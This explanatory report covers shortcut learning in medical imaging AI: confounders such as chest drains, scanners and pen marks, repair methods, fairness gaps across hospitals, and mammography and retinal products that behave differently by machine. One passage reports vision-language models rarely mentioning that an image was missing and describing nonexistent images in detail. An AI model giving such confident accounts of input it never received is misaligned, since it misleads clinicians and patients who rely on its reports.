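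Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" when one label covers several distinct groups and nobody has recorded which group each image belongs to. Hidden stratification does not always involve a shortcut. They also examined a hip fracture model from Adelaide that had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total, so they had little effect on the overall score.

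A radiologist might not spot such a pattern, so the researchers also tried an automatic search. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. In the high-error group, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a collection of bone X-rays, the method barely separated the images with metal implants from the rest.

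More recent papers treat hidden stratification as an unsolved problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail do not always match the patient details developers have on record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a weakness in grouping images by a model's features. Training pushes a network to discard differences that do not help it predict the label, so the features may not separate the group an auditor needs to find. *RoentMod* (March 2026) still lists medical devices among the well-established causes of shortcuts.

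### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. About 3% of the 23,602 images showed a fracture, and the model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers could also predict from the same images which scanner had taken the picture (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

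Hospitals treat patients differently when they suspect a fracture, for example by sending them to a different department with its own scanner. Such details of care are therefore informative, and they predicted fractures better (AUC 0.89) than the image did. Adding the image to them did not improve the prediction.

Researchers tested whether a model that detects fractures in X-rays depended on differences between patients and in their care. They paired each test X-ray showing a fracture with one that didn't, chosen either at random or from a similar patient. The AUC was 0.77 with random pairs and 0.76 with pairs matched by age and sex, so matching by those two alone would not have revealed the problem. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they added scanner, department and other details of care.

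However, the model was unusually weak. To save time, the researchers used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced the network's features to ten numbers per image. Many fracture lines were probably no longer visible at that resolution, and the scanner was the largest source of variation in the features. The result shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 with no measurable ability to detect fractures, but not that fracture software generally works this way.

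Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide hip fracture model, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Its developers had used one network to find the hip and crop the image, and a second to look for a fracture at much higher resolution. They also had more than twice as many training images, and fractures were four times as common. The Adelaide records contained fewer details to match on, so the test was somewhat easier to pass. Passing it also did not mean that the model worked equally well for everyone, since it missed more of the subtle fractures.

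The perfect score in the Mount Sinai study was for identifying the scanner, but later papers sometimes overstate the result. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from April 2026, cites it as a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures with perfect accuracy. Badgeley and colleagues did not test a product in either hospital.

### Pen marks beside moles

Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and often mark the skin with a violet surgical pen before removing them. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images.

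The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without pen marks, then again with marks beside them. They also cropped the marks out of the images. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With pen marks | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
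| Cropped to remove the marks | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Because the moles were the same, this is more direct evidence than the drain or scanner audits could provide. Winkler and colleagues suggest that pen marks were more common in the training images of melanomas, which would make sense if doctors had marked the moles that worried them most.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity because every mole in the second set had ink beside it, so the scores rose together. The AUC could fall more in a clinic that marks only some moles, as it can in a hospital where only one of two scanners raises scores. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than images that never had ink. The surrounding skin may have misled the classifier too, or the classifier may work better when the mole fills the frame.

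The mistakes caused by pen marks in this test would have led to unnecessary biopsies rather than missed cancers. Staff who know about the problem can avoid it by taking the photograph before marking the skin, as Winkler and colleagues recommend. They tested a marketed product on images they had taken for the experiment, so their results do not show how often pen marks affected patients in ordinary care.

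### Predicting beer from knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, a task they chose because the images should not reveal the answer. They used more than 25,000 images from a large US arthritis study, and the predictions were better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

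Models could identify the clinic from a knee X-ray with 98.2% accuracy and the patient's sex with 98.7%, according to ZME Science, and they could also identify the make of the X-ray machine. Eating and drinking habits differ between regions and between men and women, so a model that detects the clinic or the patient's sex can predict diet without finding any trace of it in the knee.

The researchers had little success removing such clues. When they stopped a model from using one, it used another it had previously ignored, Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. He added that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use a model to discover new patterns in medicine. The same caution seems sensible for reports that AI can predict an unexpected trait from a scan.

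Nobody proposed using the beer model in a clinic, and the experiment is weaker evidence about software that detects disease. A knee has no visible sign of beer drinking, so the models could only use indirect clues, whereas a fractured hip usually has a visible sign that a model can learn.

The bean model also came with saliency maps, which highlighted parts of the knee even though nothing there was relevant. Such maps can also mislead when the disease is real. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports tests of whether models still worked when parts of medical images were covered. On chest X-rays, the tests gave strong evidence that the models used irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy figures revealed no shortcut, but the paper cautions that a model can focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

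### How much of the evidence concerns products

The melanoma classifier is the only model in these audits that was definitely on sale. COVID-Net reached hospitals, but perhaps only for research. These are the best-known cases and not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of products rely on shortcuts.

*Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, a 2026 review, cites some similar evidence about a second product, software that grades knee arthritis and had both FDA clearance and a CE mark. Researchers flipped the X-rays horizontally, which should not affect the severity of the arthritis, and found inconsistent results between left and right knees in 13.6% of cases. The grade could therefore depend on something irrelevant, though the test does not identify a shortcut.

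An ordinary accuracy test does not show which cue a product uses. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) tested a commercial product on stored X-rays from 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The product had an AUC of 0.923, a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66.0%. Such a test is still useful because the software is meant for patients like these, and a shortcut that failed in them would have lowered the score. However, it would not detect a shortcut that works in that hospital but fails in another.

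Evidence may be scarce partly because developers remove shortcuts before they sell a product. The Adelaide model shows that this can be done, at least for shortcuts based on scanners and details of care. Badgeley and colleagues also inferred from a public description of OsteoDetect, an FDA-authorised fracture detector, that its developers had trained it to outline the fracture itself. Recognising the scanner would help little with that task. But the melanoma classifier and the knee software had both been approved with their problems still present. FDA's requirement to test marking software on different types of equipment might expose a scanner shortcut, but it could miss a reliance on chest drains, because a test set could include every scanner and still consist mostly of patients who already have drains.

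The other possible reason is that outsiders rarely get to examine products. DeGrave and colleagues had to rebuild even academic models, and companies have less reason than academics to share theirs. But outsiders can test a product without seeing inside the model. Winkler and colleagues did this with access to the product, some patients, a camera and a pen. A hospital that already uses pneumothorax software could compare the software's scores for patients with and without drains. Deciding what to test is harder, because without the training data an outsider has to guess which cues the model might have learned.

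A lack of testing seems the more likely explanation, since two approved products had problems that simple tests could reveal. Those two results don't give a failure rate for the hundreds of products on sale, especially since researchers are more likely to publish a test that finds something wrong. A missed shortcut could also spread further than before. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that when developers build several models on one large pretrained model, a shortcut in the original can end up in all of them.

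## Experiments that try to detect and remove shortcuts

The auditors found the chest-drain shortcut because a radiologist noticed a pattern in one model's mistakes. Other researchers have tried to search for shortcuts more systematically and to retrain models not to use them. These fixes often work when the researchers know the shortcut and test on data from the same source. They are less reliable at another hospital, and most do nothing about a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

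### Looking for a shortcut

The quickest check is a saliency map. If the map highlights a text marker instead of the lung, the auditor has a reason to investigate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points out that auditors usually look at these maps one image at a time, without a statistical test, and have to recognise the cue by eye. Many cues can't be recognised this way. For example, models can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it.

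Maps can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines them into one summary. It classified breast ultrasound images reliably, but the patches that best matched its summary often lay outside the lesion. The network may have used the background as a shortcut, but these matches do not prove it, because each patch in a transformer also picks up information from the rest of the image.

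Achara and colleagues compare models across a whole test set instead of relying on inspection by eye. They divide each image into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each of three models: the model under test, one that predicts the patient's sex, and one that detects the disease but was trained on data balanced by sex. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model is probably using sex as a shortcut. The auditor no longer has to see the cue but still has to suspect beforehand that the model uses sex.

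A second approach is to test the model on images where the cue and the disease do not occur together, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. This needs a label for the cue on every image. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used drain labels that another model had generated for X-rays without a collapsed lung. They looked at five of those images and found that three were labelled "no drain" but contained one. This approach also needs enough cases in each group. In a Spanish collection they used, the test set had 82 collapsed lungs, and only 4 came from one of the two makes of scanner.

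The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to the cue. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets so that racial groups matched in age and in how common each disease was. This removed part of the apparent difference in the models' error rates.

Editing the cue into an image avoids that problem, because everything else should stay the same. *RoentMod* is an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. When tested on the edited X-rays, many publicly available models also gave higher scores for diseases that had not been added, as if they were partly measuring how ill the patient looked. However, the generator may change more than intended. If it learned from X-rays in which most collapsed lungs had drains, it might add a drain along with the collapsed lung, and the auditor could not tell which had changed the score.

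Auditors can also try to predict the cue from the model's internal features, but success shows only that the model encodes the cue. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes comparing how the last layer weights those features to predict the disease with how a similar layer weights them to predict the cue. Similar weights suggest that the diagnosis draws on the same information.

### Repairs when the cue is known

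The simplest repair is to rebalance the training data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays: 475 of men with fluid around the lung, 475 of women without it, 25 of men without it and 25 of women with it. A model can be right 95% of the time by recognising the patient's sex. If the developer shows the model each of the 50 rare images 19 times as often, sex no longer predicts fluid in the training data. The drawback is that repeating images adds no new patients, so the model still has only 25 women with fluid to learn from.

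Developers can also remove the cue from the image. Cropping removes a pen mark beside a mole, but not the traces a scanner leaves throughout an image. *Drop the shortcuts* describes a less targeted approach, in which developers randomly alter the training images. The alterations made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

The third repair changes the features themselves. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the cue from the features, and the training procedure minimises

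disease error − λ × cue error,

so it favours features from which the second classifier does badly. The number λ sets how much this matters relative to detecting the disease. Another version splits the features into two sets, one for the disease and one for the cue, and minimises

average error on both tasks + λ × dependence between the two sets.

Feature disentanglement tries to reduce the dependence between two sets of features. Researchers can measure this dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only if the two sets are statistically independent, or with mutual information, which a separate network has to estimate.

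In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods on handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image. For chest X-rays from Stanford, the task was to detect fluid around the lung, and the cue was the patient's sex. For retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the cue was a filter that the researchers applied to some images. They selected training images so that cue and disease went together in 95% of them, and trained five models with each method. They then tested the models on the original test set, one where cue and disease were unrelated, and one where the training pattern was reversed.

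The table gives average results for six of the ten methods. The column for reading sex shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified the patient's sex from the features meant for the disease. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC, X-rays, original test | AUC, X-rays, pattern reversed | AUC, retinal scans, pattern reversed | Sex read correctly | Training on X-rays, minutes |
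|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

Without a repair, the X-ray model had an AUC of 0.79 on the original test set, which would not have looked alarming, but it did slightly worse than chance when the pattern reversed. Distance correlation alone barely helped, probably because when sex and fluid go together in 95% of images, any features that detect fluid also correlate with sex, so the penalty discourages the model from using features that detect either one.

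Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. On the X-rays, however, the combination scored only 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone, well within the variation between models. It had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans, where the cue was artificial. Rebalancing is a sensible first step for a developer with a known, labelled cue, and it needs the fewest resources. It left sex readable 67% of the time but barely reduced accuracy on the X-rays.

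The benchmark is a favourable test because the researchers chose the cue, labelled every image and made the link unusually strong. Repairs generally helped less when the link was weaker. Müller and Berens note that a model may switch to another cue, as the knee X-ray models did.

### Race, age and sex

Cropping doesn't remove a cue that is spread through the whole image, as a patient's race seems to be. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance held up on data from other institutions.

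The researchers found no ordinary explanation for the models' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The X-ray models still predicted race when the researchers removed bone density information. One ninth of the image was usually enough for nearly the same performance. When the researchers covered the regions highlighted by saliency maps, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

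Race may be harder to detect in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested models on heart ultrasound videos. The models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

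Training a model to predict race does not show whether a disease model uses race. Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues examined that question in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) and tested whether repairs last. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four findings, four patient characteristics (age, race, sex, and race with sex), six training methods (including ordinary training, rebalancing and adversarial training), 12 settings and 3 random starts. For each model they measured the fairness gap, which for most findings was the difference between two groups in the share of diseased patients the model missed.

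With ordinary training, the gap for enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was 20 percentage points. Models that encoded more information about a patient characteristic tended to have larger gaps. Several correction methods closed the gap on new X-rays from the same hospital while keeping a similar AUC.

The researchers then ran the Boston models on five other collections and compared the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. For the gap between age groups in detecting fluid around the lung, the correlation was 0.98. But in 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and characteristic, the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more it was positive but below 0.5. Overall accuracy was much more predictable, since models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere.

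A gap in error rates between men and women can reappear when a model is used in a new place. One model, trained on Stanford data to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, was about equally likely to call ill men and ill women healthy. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

A developer could therefore repair a model, show that it is equally accurate for every group at the test hospitals, and mislead a buyer with that true claim by selling the model to a hospital where it is not. Certification before sale can cover a repair only at the hospitals that took part in the test. A broader claim needs evidence from many more hospitals or a check at each new one. Yang and colleagues call for continued monitoring of each group after installation. Zhang advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own data,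 as Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

To estimate a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital would need roughly 250 confirmed cases in each group. At the rate of collapsed lungs in the Boston data, 3.4%, that means more than 7,000 X-rays per group, which is a lot of work for one hospital.

Across 42 combinations of outside collection, finding and patient characteristic, choosing the model that encoded the least about the characteristic gave smaller gaps between groups than choosing the model that was fairest in Boston. Adversarial training did best of the six methods. But making models fairer sometimes made their scores less reliable as probabilities for some groups. These were research models. Hospitals also label their images differently, so some of the gaps may reflect the labels and not the models.

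### Large pretrained models, with and without the image

Many developers now start from a large model pretrained on huge numbers of images, often paired with text. The evidence so far is discouraging about whether this makes models less reliant on quirks of one dataset. Pedersen and colleagues cite a test of six such models, all of which did better on chest X-rays with drains than without. They also tested one of the six, MedCLIP, with a newly trained last layer, and its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than in the original audit, but it rests on the unreliable drain labels. The *RoentMod* experiments also found that large pretrained models used signs of one disease to predict another.

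Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can take a different shortcut by working out the answer from the question alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

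The models rarely mentioned that the image was missing. In a separate test, they described visual details of a nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked one model for a diagnosis, it often named a serious disease such as melanoma. If an upload fails in a clinic, such a model could fail silently by returning a confident report on an image it never received.

Other models lose more when the image is removed. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) found drops of 7 to 20 percentage points in small models, two of which fell below the 25% expected from guessing. In *PathoJev* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue fell from 94.6% to 62.1% on one benchmark. A larger version was barely better with the image, at 95.1%, but much better at guessing without it, at 86.2%.

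High accuracy without the image shows that the questions give away the answers, but the model may still use an image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping the question and swapping the X-ray. A model that correctly says a patient has fluid around the lung should change its answer when it gets an X-ray from a patient without fluid, and keep it when the new patient also has fluid.

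They tried this on eight systems whose weights anyone can download, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems received both image and question, two received only the question, and one received only the image.

- LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the image.
- Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the finding changed and 14% when it did not, so its answers did not follow the finding.
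- The other three vision-language models and the image-only system changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the finding changed, and 18% to 26% when it did not.

So even the models that used the image left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer. Errors in the labels, which mostly came from reports, may explain some of this. But two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82% against the same kind of labels, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

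Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem. One of the text-only systems scored 55.3% overall, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral-Small-4. It scored 91.8% on the questions where the finding was always present, but a system that always said yes would have scored 100% on those. Developers could run the swap test on any vision-language product before sale, since it needs only labelled X-rays and access to the product.

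### Someone has to name the cue

The swap test is unusual because the tester does not need to suspect a particular cue, but for the same reason it can miss a cue that usually appears with the disease. If most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs show chest drains and most of the others do not, a model that looks for drains will change its answers when it should and pass.

Nearly all the other methods require someone to have already identified the cue. An auditor has to know about drains to compare patients with and without them, as does a developer to rebalance the data. Even a known cue can be difficult to label. Stanford's public X-rays have no drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a model to find drains. The model scored an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, and the researchers discarded every X-ray on which it was uncertain.

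*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) looked for shortcuts based on characteristics with clear categories, such as scanner model. It warns that an AI model may also use hidden or continuously varying characteristics, and leaves fixing those shortcuts to future work. Automatic searches can group a model's errors without anyone naming a cue first, but according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a person still has to review the groups and decide what the errors in each have in common.

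*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. It concludes that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. Readers therefore usually cannot tell whether a published model's developers found no shortcut or never looked for one.

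## One product in different hospitals and on different machines

A hospital that buys imaging software can test how it behaves on the hospital's own images, even though it usually can't find out which cues the model relies on. The cheapest test is to run the software on stored images from patients whose outcomes are known. In a silent trial, the hospital runs it on live cases without showing clinicians the output. Researchers have used both methods on marketed products and on systems close to the market. The same software often behaved very differently from one machine or clinic to the next.

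### Three mammography machines in Switzerland

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested ProFound AI, a commercial product from iCAD. They ran it on 22,673 mammograms that a Swiss screening programme had taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites, using machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. Radiologists had found 115 cancers on these mammograms, and 15 more women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a screen the radiologists had judged normal.

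The software gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each one. The threshold for all the machines together was 23. The table gives the results, and some of its counts are sums of published counts.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
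| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 62 | 33 | 20 | 115 |
| **Same threshold (23)** | | | | |
| Cancers flagged | 67 (90.5%) | 23 (65.7%) | 19 (90.5%) | 109 (83.8%) |
| Share of mammograms flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Cancers flagged | 65 (87.8%) | 27 (77.1%) | 19 (90.5%) | 111 (85.4%) |
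| Share of mammograms flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |

With a threshold of 23, the software missed a third of the cancers on images from Philips machines, although its overall sensitivity was 83.8%, close to the radiologists' 88.5%. Of the 16 cancers that radiologists had found and the software missed, 12 were on Philips images. The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because only 35 of the 130 cancers were on Philips images. If the share had been one in ten, the overall sensitivity would have been 88%, and the problem would have been even harder to see.

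The software gave Philips images lower scores, with a median of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Among cancers found at screening, the median was 28 for Philips and about 75 for each of the other two. Differences between the women do not seem to explain this, because a gap of about 10 points in the average score remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors. The Philips images were also clear enough for the radiologists to find 33 of the 35 cancers.

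Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. The researchers also mention image processing and breast positioning as possible causes.

Neither the screening programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference, and iCAD had licensed the product for all three machines. A more obvious problem was that one site had a machine that was incompatible with the software until September 2023, so the researchers had to leave out that machine's 4,256 examinations.

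A programme that tracked only the share of mammograms the software flagged would probably have worried about the wrong machines. The radiologists sent 6.3% of all mammograms to a consensus meeting because at least one of them had seen something abnormal. Compared with that rate, the software's 5.0% on the Philips machines looks reasonable and its 23.5% on the Siemens machines looks alarming.

Using separate thresholds for the different machines partly fixed the problem. On the Philips machines, the software caught four more cancers but flagged about 200 more mammograms. On the Siemens machines, where the threshold went up, it caught two fewer cancers. Across the programme, the number of flagged mammograms fell from about 4,200 to about 2,900, which would spare radiologists a lot of work.

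Sensitivity on the Philips machines was still 77.1%. Some of the remaining gap comes from the rule for choosing thresholds, which gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Specificity was 92.0% on Philips and 87.6% on Siemens, so the programme could lower the Philips threshold further and accept more false alarms. The software may also rank Philips patients less well. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens, but with 35 cancers a gap of that size could be due to chance.

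The results with separate thresholds are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had too few cancers to set some aside for testing, so they chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. The whole comparison simulates the software deciding alone, whereas iCAD sells it as an aid to a radiologist, who would catch some of its misses.

Separate thresholds do not help a radiologist who looks at the score itself. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on a Philips machine but falls below the threshold of 37 on a Siemens machine, so a radiologist who reads images from both has to remember which scale applies. The programme could instead apply the right threshold and show only whether the software flagged the image. Blum and colleagues think that a single threshold may be more practical, that programmes might standardise their machines, and that some programmes should not use the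 software on certain machines.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

The same machine can also start to produce different images. Blum and colleagues warn that an update to a mammography machine's software may affect the AI. This happened in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, where researchers tested Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women, all taken on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on images from an older Hologic model but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

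With the threshold that Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was set at the wrong level.

Kheiron then used some of the Grampian data to set a local threshold. The researchers found that the monthly recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. Mia had not changed, but the information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. Recall rates were between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it.

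This is good evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because the mix of women attending four machines is unlikely to have changed on four different dates. The first human readers saw the same images and their recall rate stayed below 10% throughout, so the upgrade apparently had no important effect on their decisions.

Separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade (0.27 and 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1) lowered Mia's recall rate to 13.0% on images that Kheiron had not used for calibration. With these thresholds, Mia flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader flagged 261 but recalled only 5.4% of women, so Mia still produced many more false alarms.

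Setting the local threshold also took a lot of data. Kheiron received 200 confirmed cancers, then 35 more from one upgraded machine because too few of the 200 dated from after its upgrade. The Grampian service had found 450 cancers in three years, so it would need about 16 months to collect 200. A service that waited for enough cancers after every upgrade would spend much of its time using the wrong threshold.

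### A silent trial in London

A quicker method is to adjust the threshold until the software recalls about as many women as a radiologist does. Kelly and colleagues did this with Google's mammography system in a trial at two London screening services with 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The trial was silent, meaning the system's output did not affect anyone's care. The system read the mammograms of 9,266 women, typically within 18 minutes of the screen and about two days before the first radiologist did.

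The researchers had set a threshold for each service using older mammograms, from around 2016. They checked the results after about two weeks. At one service the system would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. At the other the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the thresholds, and for the rest of the trial the system's recall rates were 6.7% and 10.0%, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both services.

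They had aimed for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold just met this target at one service, but at the other the system's recall rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's. Both figures had changed. Week-to-week variation was large, so two weeks of data gave only a rough guide to where to set the threshold.

Kelly and colleagues blame much of the mismatch on the eight years between the older mammograms and the trial. In that time, the services had introduced newer machines, the human readers had become more selective, and the mix of women had changed. In the study's stored images, the system had already recalled more of the women screened on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions (10.9%) than of those screened on an older Hologic model (6.3%). In Grampian, another company's product also recalled too many women screened on the Selenia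 Dimensions, which suggests that a hospital could learn from other products' problems with its equipment.

The AUC was 0.98, matching the result on the stored mammograms when the researchers counted cancers the same way. A made-up example shows how the ranking can stay this good while the threshold fails. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, that the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model's AUC is 0.98. The programme sets the threshold to flag 5% of the women without cancer. New machines then shift every score in the same direction by 0.4 of a standard deviation.

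| | AUC | Women flagged | Share flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machines | 0.98 | 568 | 5.7% | 72 | 8 |
| All scores move up | 0.98 | 1,133 | 11.3% | 76 | 4 |
| All scores move down | 0.98 | 267 | 2.7% | 64 | 16 |

The AUC measures only ranking, so it stays the same, but the fixed threshold now flags a different share of the women. An upward shift doubles the number of flags and halves the number of missed cancers. A downward shift does the reverse.

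In London the scores rose, and the researchers noticed within two weeks because they could count recalls without knowing who had cancer. Radiologists would also have noticed in routine use, because the planned workflow would require them to settle each disagreement between the software and the first reader.

If the scores had moved down, the software would have flagged fewer women and created less work. Staff would have had little reason to complain, and the change could have looked like an improvement. The missed cancers would have come to light over the following months and years, and only if the human reader had missed them too. A programme could still catch a shift as large as the one in the example by setting both a minimum and a maximum for the share of women flagged. The recall rate target that Kelly and colleagues describe had only a maximum. A minimum would not help if the software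 got worse at ranking but flagged as many women as before. Detecting that problem takes many confirmed cancers.

The downward error occurred on the Philips machines in Switzerland. A threshold that suited the programme as a whole was too high for them, so the AI had a low flag rate and missed many cancers.

Raising the threshold in London must also have lowered sensitivity, unless no cancer scored between the old and new thresholds. The researchers could not measure the loss when they made the change, because the women's outcomes were not yet available. The AUC of 0.98 is only partly reassuring, because it is based on 73 cancers and three months of follow-up and so leaves out nearly all the cancers that the human readers missed. It does show that the system still agreed with the readers about which women had the more obvious cancers.

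The trial harmed nobody, which is the main argument for running one before clinicians see the output. With a live system, the services would have had to resolve two weeks or more of unnecessary disagreements. But a silent trial can't show how radiologists would respond to the software. This one lasted about two months, which was too short to check whether the system worked equally well for different groups of women or how it performed after the next change of equipment.

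### Seven retinal products at two veterans' hospitals

Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy depends on how staff photograph the eye just as much as the mammography products depended on the machine. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven retinopathy products on 311,604 stored images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. They invited 23 companies, and five supplied the products. All seven had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere in the world.

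The products had to identify the patients who needed an eye examination, either because their photographs showed any retinopathy or because the photographs were ungradable. On the same images, measured against the hospitals' original grades, the products' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%.

The hospitals referred patients with even mild retinopathy, while many health systems wait until it is moderate. Some products may have been designed to refer patients only at the moderate stage, although the companies knew the hospitals' rule beforehand and could adjust their software. Because the original grades contained mistakes, the researchers had specialists regrade the photographs from 735 visits without seeing the original grades or each other's.

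The hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84% when measured against the new grades. Only one product was statistically indistinguishable from them on both measures. Two caught more of the patients who needed referral (93%) but raised more false alarms.

The product with the best specificity, 90%, missed 11 of 43 cases (26%) of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, which can cause severe loss of vision. The human graders missed none. This is a small number of patients, but these were not mild cases, which may be hard to see.

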